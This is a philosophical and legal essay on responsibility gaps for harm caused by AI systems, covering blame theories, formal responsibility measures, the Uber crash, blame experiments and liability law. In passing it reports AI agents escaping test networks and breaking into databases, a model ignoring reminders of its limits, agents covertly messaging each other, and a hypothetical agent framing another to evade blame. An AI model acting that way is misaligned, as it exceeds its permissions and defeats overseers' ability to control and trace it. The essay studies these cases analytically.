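A strict believer in retribution could answer that this is not a problem, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people who still want to punish someone will turn on scapegoats. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes this danger for drone swarms that help rescue workers. Unless organisations settle in advance who is responsible for what, the operator nearest the system tends to get the blame. It may therefore be hard to notice when nobody deserves blame, because somebody gets blamed anyway.

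### Four things that can be missing

People want more than blame after something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
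| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their actions to the people affected | A doctor can't tell a patient why diagnostic software led to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | A private contractor can't or won't explain its software's mistakes over welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who see that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | A manager sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is somebody else's concern |

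Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher wrote mainly about gaps in culpability. Other responsibility gaps can occur when someone is culpable, or even when there is no harm. A doctor's diagnosis may be correct, for example, and a manager may be clearly to blame for a leak of users' data. Some of these gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long made decisions that no single official could explain, and outsourcing the software brings in a company with commercial reasons to withhold information.

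A remedy for one gap can leave another open. Software that displays its reasoning might help the doctor talk to the patient, but explaining a crash afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. Compensation without proof of fault would help the victims but might do little to change the manager's mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci put more hope in teaching people what a system can't do and what their own duties are. That should prevent some harms, and it makes blame fairer if those people then act recklessly.

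### Blame for taking the risk

The most direct objection is that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. The engineer couldn't have predicted this particular accident, but is plainly to blame for failing to take care. An engineer who knew of a high risk and ignored it would be even more to blame.

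Königs therefore asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to name human conduct that is blameworthy when an ordinary machine does the damage but blameless when an autonomous one does. Carelessness and malice don't qualify, and Königs thinks nobody has specified anything that does.

Matthias noticed part of this objection. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warnings, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what the lift did. The two are hard to separate. If a man fires a gun over a wall into a busy street and kills someone, we blame him for the death as well as for pulling the trigger, even though he didn't know whom he would hit.

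In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), the philosopher Marc Champagne defends the idea of a responsibility gap against Königs. He argues that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous agent does. Once such a robot is in the world, no causal link connects its particular decisions to its makers, so even a morally perfect company would have no say in them. If nothing the company did is linked to the harm, he argues, it is a mistake to call the company negligent.

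This may be true of the robots Champagne has in mind, whose autonomy is close to free will, but it describes current systems poorly. Training and an operator's instructions influence what a model does but don't fully determine it, as Anthropic found with its Claude models. Champagne also says that people can refuse to release autonomous robots, or demand that whoever releases them answer for the results. This is close to the position he criticises, since it places the important choice before the release.

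Danaher's better reply is that the charge of recklessness doesn't fit every case. We don't blame the makers of other useful devices for every injury, and it would be unfair to blame developers for behaviour that nobody could reasonably have expected. Suppose a developer tests a driving system thoroughly, publishes its limits, and finds that it kills half as many people per mile as human drivers do. Releasing it is probably the right decision, but it will still kill somebody, and there may be nobody to blame for that death.

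So the denial that there is a responsibility gap holds when someone released a system carelessly, but a smaller gap remains. Most of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents fall outside it. The Claude incidents, for example, depended on avoidable mistakes in how people had set up the exercises. The gap should also shrink with experience. The first developer whose agent breaks out of a test in some new way may have a good excuse, but the next one will have read about that case and won't have the same excuse.

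### Employees, animals and bridges

Other critics accept that nobody is to blame for some of these harms but deny that this is unusual. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible. An owner may also be blameless when a dog that has never shown aggression bites a visitor.

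An employee is a different case. Himmelreich, whose definition Königs quotes, says that a responsibility gap exists when a simple agent does something that no one is responsible for, but that a human would have been responsible for if a human had done it. Suppose that a company replaces its file clerk with an AI agent, and the agent deletes the only backups. If the clerk had deleted them, knowing what they were, the clerk would have been to blame. Now there is no clerk to blame. The managers may have supervised the agent as carefully as they supervised the clerk, in which case they aren't to blame instead.

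Königs replies that this depends on which human one imagines, since a clerk who had received a misleading list of files might also have been blameless. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but the comparison still matters where companies give agents jobs that used to require a responsible person. Replacing a clerk, pilot or doctor with a machine sometimes removes someone who could be blamed, unlike replacing a bridge or a guard dog.

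Champagne rejects the comparison with accidents for another reason. The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas compared a soldier who deploys an AI weapon with one who shoots an arrow into a war zone after taking all reasonable precautions. If the arrow kills someone it shouldn't, the soldier isn't responsible. Champagne answers that an arrow goes astray by malfunctioning, whereas an autonomous weapon can pick the wrong victim while working as designed. A better comparison would be the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which nobody would issue to the police because its bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to go.

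The revolver example is a good argument for not issuing the gun and for blaming whoever does, so it supports Königs as much as Champagne. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a more practical difficulty with the bridge example. Engineers have long experience of what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but people are still arguing about the standard for AI. If AI engineers set that standard themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when a well-informed outsider would disagree.

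Some philosophers, including Himmelreich and Tigard according to Königs, deny that these gaps arise. Königs himself thinks they may exist but needn't worry us much, partly because careless or malicious people still face the threat of blame. Champagne finds this incoherent, like talking about a calamity that bothers nobody. Their disagreement on this point is mainly about the meaning of "gap". Königs uses it to mean only that nobody is responsible because of the system's autonomy, and it can be harmless for nobody to be responsible. He accepts that if the word also implied that somebody ought to be responsible, he would be claiming that there are no gaps.

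### Is the trouble a lack of control?

A third group of critics thinks that looking for somebody to blame distracts from the real problem, which is that people have given up control of something they should control. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp make this argument in work on responsibility and control gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

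It is useful to distinguish not knowing who is to blame from nobody being to blame. After a car crash, investigators may be unable to find out which of five companies changed a setting. Someone is to blame, but the investigators don't know who. In another case, they may find that everyone behaved properly and that nobody was in a position to stop the car. Better records would help only in the first case.

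Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an AI agent that receives a lawful task, goes beyond its instructions and pays strangers through an online labour platform to carry out parts of a crime. The strangers don't know what they are contributing to, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer didn't foresee the plan. Krook argues that this leaves a gap in responsibility because none of them fully controls the agent.

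To keep enough control over AI systems, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend an approach called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. First, the people and machines together must respond to the reasons of all the relevant parties, such as a road-safety agency as well as a driver. Second, for each important action, at least one person who helps design or use the system must understand what it can and can't do, and accept that others may rightly hold them to account for the action. A company could check the second condition before releasing Krook's agent by asking who that person is.

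Defenders of the gap can accept nearly all of this. For Matthias, nobody was to blame because control was lacking, so control was already in step 1. The critics draw a different conclusion from it. If blame is the problem, a volunteer might solve it, and *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm just by declaring it. A volunteer would give the victims someone to question and perhaps an apology, but the declaration would not give anyone a way to stop the next agent.

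### What logicians add

Most of this debate uses "control" loosely, but Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov define it exactly for groups in which each member acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the others have already done. A member is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. A gap is any combination of choices that leads to a bad outcome for which no member is responsible.

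*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a prisoner on death row who will be spared only if a clemency board and then the governor both agree. If the board refuses, the prisoner dies and neither the board nor the governor is responsible. The board couldn't have guaranteed a reprieve, because the governor might have refused too. The governor couldn't have prevented the death either, because the governor can't overrule the board.

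Software can have the same structure. Suppose an agent will delete a company's backups unless its developer builds in an approval step and the operator then turns it on.

| Developer | Operator | Backups | Who could have guaranteed their safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the step | Turns it on | Safe | No harm to answer for |
| Builds the step | Leaves it off | Lost | The operator |
| Leaves it out | Has nothing to turn on | Lost | Nobody |

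The last row is a gap, but the developer could have avoided it by building the step. Then either the backups would have survived or the operator would have been responsible for losing them. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this second-order responsibility: responsibility for nobody being responsible. In larger groups there can be a gap at that level too, which raises the question of third-order responsibility, and so on. They prove that if a group of *n* members brings about a bad outcome, somebody is responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

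This result is encouraging for anyone designing an organisation, but it doesn't refute Matthias, because the *n* members can include machines. If an AI agent acts last and could have prevented the harm, the agent is the responsible member, which closes the mathematical gap but leaves the moral gap unchanged. Jiang and Naumov say that, for now, the owners and manufacturers of such agents should probably take over their responsibility. This is a moral judgement and not part of the proof.

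The definition can also be more lenient or harsher than ordinary blame. Most people would blame the developer in the last row straight away, since leaving out a safeguard is careless even if someone else might have failed to use it. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. Hardly anyone would blame the uncle, but he is responsible by their definition because driving on would have guaranteed that there was no collision. The lorry driver is not responsible by the same definition.

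### Would wants close the gap?

Steps 1 to 3 of Matthias's argument don't depend on whether a machine feels or wants anything. They would apply equally to a robot with feelings and desires if its makers couldn't predict its behavior. The lack of wants may matter in step 4. Champagne reduces the problem to the formula "autonomous + unfeeling = responsibility gap", and Sparrow thinks that a machine capable of real suffering could be a proper target of punishment.

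But wants alone would not be enough to close the gap. Sparrow draws a comparison with child soldiers, who have desires, feel pain and make decisions, but still can't bear the blame for a massacre because they don't fully understand what they are doing. A machine that wanted electricity and feared being switched off might be in the same position. It would also need to understand moral reasons and be able to act on them. List and Véliz disagree about whether it could have that understanding without feelings. If List is right, a machine might one day close the gap without having any felt desires.

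Even a machine that deserved blame would close only the gap in culpability. The doctor would still be unable to explain the diagnosis, and the welfare contractor would still keep quiet. Sparrow adds that the machine would have moral claims on us. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but destroying such a robot would be as serious as killing a soldier.

Machines that merely seem to have wants also pose a danger. Danaher describes experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to robots that looked human, and less to robots that explained what they were doing. Neither appearance nor explanation should affect whether a robot deserves blame. A manufacturer could exploit this by building a human-looking robot that doesn't explain its actions, so that people blame the robot for harm the company is responsible for.

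### Facts, and what blame is for

Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers can measure how often a system does something its developers failed to predict, and study whether more testing would have revealed it. Investigators can find out what a company knew when it released a product. Psychologists can study whether victims are satisfied with compensation when nobody is punished, and economists can study whether companies become less careful when they can say that nobody was at fault.

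Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on those facts. One example is the developer whose well-tested driving system halves the number of deaths and then kills a cyclist. Someone who thinks blame is for giving wrongdoers what they deserve should see no problem with blaming nobody here, since nobody did wrong. Someone who thinks blame exists to make people careful will ask whether anything else, such as having to pay for every death, keeps the developer careful. For Sparrow, blame is also a form of respect for the dead, and even with payment and fewer deaths overall, the cyclist's family would still not know who answers for the death. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. That is right about the cyclist, but not about the lift, the aircraft or the hired strangers, where much still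 depends on what the makers could have found out before they switched the machine on.

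## How is responsibility divided among developers, operators and users?

Several organisations are usually involved in an AI system that does harm, and each may have made only a small mistake. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty as the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of the key people was hard to see. Nissenbaum listed three other obstacles to holding people responsible: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies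 that own software without being liable for it.

Several people may well be at fault, unlike in a responsibility gap, but it is hard to work out which ones and how much each is to blame.

### What each party controls and can know

| Party | Controls | Usually knows | Often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the decision to release the model | How the model behaves in tests | Where people will put it and what they will ask for |
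| Contractor | The part it builds, such as a network or a set of tests | How that part works | What a model might do with a flaw in it |
| Operator | Permissions, instructions, supervision and the off switch | What the system can reach | How the developer trained the model |
| User | The task and its wording | What the task is for | What the system can reach and how it will go about the task |

One company can have several of these roles. In the Claude incidents of 2026, Anthropic was both developer and operator, and an outside firm had set up the exercises. When the roles are separate, the party that knows about a danger often can't remove it. A developer may know that its model persists with impossible tasks but not that a customer's network is open, while the contractor who left it open may know nothing about the model. The operator deals with both and can ask what they know, which is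 a good reason to expect more of operators than of users.

The system also has some control, since it selects among the actions available to it. But if it can't deserve blame, it is responsible only in the sense that it helped cause the harm.

### Measuring a share

Saying that everyone was a cause doesn't help much with dividing responsibility. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure it in 2004. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, nobody could have, but a single vote would have mattered if five of the other voters had switched sides. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

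1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, k is 5 and each has degree 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

In an invented case that resembles the Claude incidents, a company tests a model's hacking skills on a network that is supposed to be sealed, but a contractor has left it open to the internet. The operator's instructions state no limits, and the model breaks into a stranger's database. If changing any one of the open network, the missing limits or the model's action would have kept the database safe, each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

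Now suppose two contractors each left an opening, either opening was enough, and the model used both at once. Closing one would have made a difference only if the other had been closed too, so k is 1 for each contractor and each has degree 1/2. If there is again only one contractor, but the model would have ignored any limit, the operator's silence made no difference and has degree 0.

| | All three needed | Two sufficient openings | Model would have ignored a limit |
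|---|---|---|---|
| First contractor's opening | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second contractor's opening | None | 1/2 | None |
| Operator's silence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model going ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The totals don't come to 1 because each number measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, and an outcome can depend completely on several parties at once. If a safe opens only when three people turn their keys, its opening depends completely on each of them, so none of them is only one-third responsible.

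Filling in the operator's row requires finding out whether a stated limit would have stopped the model. Anthropic's replays of the Claude incidents provide such evidence. Opus 4.7 stopped every time when the researchers added an explicit prohibition, but Mythos 5 sometimes continued after a reminder of its limits. With Mythos 5, the operator's degree of responsibility could therefore be 1 in some runs and 0 in others.

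The order of events also matters. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's throw is not a cause, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if the model got out through the first contractor's opening and never used the second, the second contractor has degree 0. The first has degree 1 or 1/2, depending on whether it is reasonable to consider a situation in which the second opening existed but the model failed to use it. Calculating these degrees requires knowing which opening the model used, and may also require judging which alternatives are realistic.

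### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting, averaged over the possible situations and weighted by probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought every rifle was equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

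In the invented case, suppose a careful contractor would have estimated a 30% chance that leaving the network open would lead to this break-in, and that in all those situations the break-in would not have happened without the opening. The degree of blame is then 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If there was also a second opening in a third of those situations, the degree of blame falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.25.

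If the contractor never thought about the danger, the blame is 0 based on what the contractor actually believed, but still 0.3 based on what the contractor should have known. Chockler and Halpern compare a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. The formula can use either state of knowledge but doesn't determine which one to use, and most disputes about AI are mainly about that choice.

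Distinguishing responsibility from blame is especially useful when judging users. If an employee asks an agent to cut the storage bill and it deletes the only backups, the request has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the deletion wouldn't have happened without it. The employee's blame is close to 0 if nobody could have expected the request to lead to this. The blame formula needs only probabilities, so it also gives a value for the model, but calling that value "blame" doesn't make the model a fitting target of blame.

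Chockler and Halpern's measure can also assign responsibility where Jiang and Naumov's stricter definition assigns it to nobody, as when the clemency board refused to spare the prisoner on death row. The board's refusal has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the governor would have agreed to a reprieve, and 1/2 if the governor would have refused too.

Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility to group members than either a simple test of whether each member had made the difference or a model based on how far off each member's count was.

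### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether his decision was wrong also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

For AI, two other omissions, duty and profit, matter at least as much. A contractor who promised to seal a network and one who was only asked to install cables may have the same degree of responsibility and the same knowledge, but only the first broke a promise. If an operator skipped a safety check to save money, many people would say it should bear more of the cost than a volunteer who skipped the same check.

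The measure also assigns each person less responsibility as more people are careless. If ten contractors each left an opening that was sufficient on its own, and the model used all of them, each would have degree 1/10. That is a reasonable description of how little any one of them mattered, but as a rule for dividing compensation it would reward a careless firm for working alongside other careless firms. Chockler and Halpern note that American law often does not allow this reduction.

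### The nearest human

After an accident involving an automated system, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the machine, even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its designers.

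Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the staff relied on a misleading one, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks before the accident. Less than two weeks after it, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming mainly human error. Newspapers used that term for mistakes by the staff on duty, not by the control room's designers.

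News reports similarly concentrated on the pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them, but not on this plane.

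The pilots did make a basic mistake, which Elish doesn't deny, but she objects to a job in which a person has nothing to do for hours and must then take over within seconds. People are bad at this. An office worker who approves an AI agent's actions could be in the same position. If the agent asks for approval 300 times in an eight-hour day, the worker has an average of 96 seconds for each request, even if they do nothing else. The worker will still be recorded as having approved the request that goes wrong.

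### The Uber crash

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was both the developer and the operator. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish used the crash as an example while it was still under investigation, and it is now possible to check how well it fits.

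The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

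The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. It alerted Vasquez only when that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

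Uber's decisions mattered just as much:

- The car came with Volvo's own automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road.
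- Managers rarely checked the videos of safety drivers unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's, although Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking its rule against phones.

Vasquez's distraction and Uber's decision about the brakes probably both have degree 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because changing either would probably have prevented the death. Herzberg's decision to cross there probably has degree 1 too, which shows again why the measure can't be used alone to assign blame. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

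Criminal law treated the driver and the company very differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 a prosecutor cleared it of criminal liability (Meyer, 2019, in Fortune). Vasquez, the driver, was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023).

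Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view and a rule against using her phone, so she had much more control than the phrase "crumple zone" suggests. But the NTSB called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Researchers had known about it for decades, and Uber did little to guard against it. Vasquez deserved some blame, but it is hard to defend her being the only one convicted of a crime. It is even harder because Uber later put two people back in each car and found a way to run Volvo's brakes alongside its own system, and it could have taken both precautions before the fatal crash.

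Operators don't always become crumple zones, taking the blame for a system's failure. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, newspapers blamed a computer error and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, so it was hard to argue that they should have stepped in. An employer who gives someone an emergency button, but not the time and information to use it, creates a person to blame as well as a safeguard.

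### Whom do people blame?

Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents, chosen because they illustrate the idea. Experiments can test more directly how people divide blame between humans and machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most detailed ones, a series of five studies with almost 700 British and American participants. Participants read a short story in which an AI and a human both played a part in hacking bank accounts. They then gave the AI and the human separate ratings for causal role and blame, from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming the other less.

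In the first study, 50 participants judged a case in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack the accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants, was 0.66, where researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The next two studies, with about 160 participants each, varied who decided what.

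| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI decides to seek power and to hack banks for money | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells a human to hack banks | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack banks | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

The second and third rows are almost identical, although the AI came up with its own goal only in the third. Participants blamed an AI that sought power for itself about as much as one that chose a criminal way to carry out somebody's request. They seem to have cared more about who chose the harmful method than about where the goal came from. The user still received 49 points in the third story, despite not having asked for anything harmful. With only about 50 people per story, though, the study could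 have missed a small difference between the second and third stories.

People blamed humans more than the AI for the same role. A human who followed instructions to hack the banks received 87 points, compared with 47 for an AI that did so. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assume a human could have refused. Any assumption that no AI can refuse is out of date, since a few of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, but people may reasonably expect refusal more from a human.

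The fourth study added a developer, who had either skipped safety tests or released the AI after tests had shown it could attack banks. In both versions, participants rated the developer's causal role highly. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had only asked for money. This is some evidence against the fear that developers will escape blame when the AI itself seems blameworthy, at least when people hear exactly what the developers did. After the Uber crash, by contrast, footage of Vasquez looking down was on television within days, but the NTSB's preliminary report on the software's failures came out two months later.

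The last study kept the facts the same but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, average blame for the user fell to 28, from 50 in the earlier study. A company's lawyers could therefore shift blame just by choosing how many components to describe.

All five studies used stories about bank hacking, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier experiments with mixed results. People blamed automated cars more than their drivers, gave humans and AI similar blame in health care, and blamed a farming robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

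People who have to divide up fault may also be less willing to assign any to a machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in only 97 of 389 judgements (about 25%). The share was about 40% for judgements about a leaked manuscript and 10% for those about a weight-loss plan. When jurors then reassigned the AI's fault, more of it went to the victim or the user than proportional sharing would predict. For example, if a juror had assigned 60% to the company, 20% to the victim and 20% to the AI, proportional sharing would give the company 75% and the victim 25%. A shift toward the victim would give the victim more than 25% for the same conduct.

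### Asking for a result without asking how

Blame can also affect what people do before any harm occurs, since users who expect less blame when a machine chooses the method may be tempted to give it vague instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects their honesty.

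In the first study, 597 people did a task with ten die rolls that nobody else could see. They earned one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting a 6 every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each number, training it on examples, or setting it a general goal.

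People asked for more cheating when they could train the machine or set a goal than when they had to spell out what to report. Writing "if I roll a 2, report a 6" is openly an instruction to lie, whereas someone who asks for more profit can get a false report without explicitly requesting one. The effect appeared both when people chose to delegate and when they had to, so a preference for delegating among dishonest people can't be the whole explanation.

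Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Delegation can thus remove two obstacles to cheating, the discomfort of giving the order and the chance that someone will refuse it.

The stakes were only a few cents, and people might be more careful with a tax return. Still, the result is troubling alongside Carro and Lagnado's. Leaving the method open made people more willing to ask for dishonesty, and in the bank-hacking stories it cut the user's blame from 87 to 50. Users deserve that reduction if they had no idea what the machine might do, but not if they left the method open because they preferred not to know. Chockler and Halpern's distinction between what people knew and what they should have known is useful here, because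 a manager who expects cheating should have known about it even if they avoided finding out.

### Tracing fault among several agents

All these ways of dividing responsibility depend on knowing what happened. This is difficult when several agents pass work to one another, since a mistake by one may do no damage until others have acted on it. A common method is to give the records to a language model and ask which agent was at fault. According to Du and Chen (2026) in *Audita*, the best methods of this kind identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time on one benchmark.

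Du and Chen propose a system that would make the records harder to dispute and then calculate responsibility from them. It works like this:

1. Every agent signs each message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system adds each message to a record that nobody can secretly alter.
2. After an accident, the system traces back from the harm and sets aside any command whose effect never reached it. A second contractor's unused opening would drop out here.
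3. It gives the remaining causes a degree of responsibility based on Chockler and Halpern's measure. A failure to act, such as a supervisor's missing order to halt, counts as a possible cause too.
4. It replays the events without each suspected cause. If the harm is no less likely, the system doesn't report that cause.

Dishonest agents could exploit causal measures. Suppose one agent follows the rule "if I receive a message from the scheduler, do damage and cite that message; otherwise behave". The scheduler's harmless message is then a cause of the damage, with degree 1, and an honest replay confirms it. Du and Chen therefore separate involvement from culpability. An agent is culpable only if its own recorded conduct also broke a duty registered beforehand. This restores the element of duty that Chockler and Halpern left out.

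In tests on groups of language models solving maths problems, Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as the usual method. Du and Chen also built a set of cases modelled on public records of robot accidents. The language models acting as judges named a culprit in every case, even in genuine accidents, where Audita named nobody. That is encouraging, given how readily people blame someone for an accident, but Du and Chen designed both Audita and the cases, so it may do less well on accidents with a structure they didn't anticipate.

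The method also has requirements that many current systems don't meet. Exact replay requires fixed software that always gives the same output from the same starting point, so for most commercial models a replay gives only a probability. All communication also has to go through the record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone but found their own way to exchange messages, which such a record could miss.

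A record also cannot establish a duty that nobody wrote down. In the invented case, the record would show that the model broke into the database and which opening it used. But the operator had stated no limits, so the system would contain no registered rule for the model to break. The operator could be found culpable under that system only if someone had made stating limits part of the operator's job.

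## How do courts and legislatures assign liability for what an AI does?

Courts hold people to unwritten duties. A driver has to take reasonable care even on a road without signs, and a company that uses an AI agent may have to restrict the agent even if the company's contract with the developer never mentioned limits. But many legal rules depend on intent, and an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense.

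The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Prosecutors can charge an employee who breaks into a rival's computers, but if an agent does it, they have nobody to charge for the break-in itself, and the developer and operator may truthfully say they never wanted it. In October Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable. Later that month Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

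Weil's warning does not apply to every break-in, because victims can often sue without proving that anyone meant to harm them. They usually have to prove instead that somebody was careless or a product was defective. The difficult case is when an agent does something criminal even though everyone around it took reasonable care.

### Judging the people behind the agent

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts can assign liability without finding that an AI had intentions. They recommend objective standards, which compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. A court would ask whether the people who designed, trained and used a program took reasonable care to reduce its risks. Where a rule requires intention, the court could presume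 that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, but people or companies would still pay.

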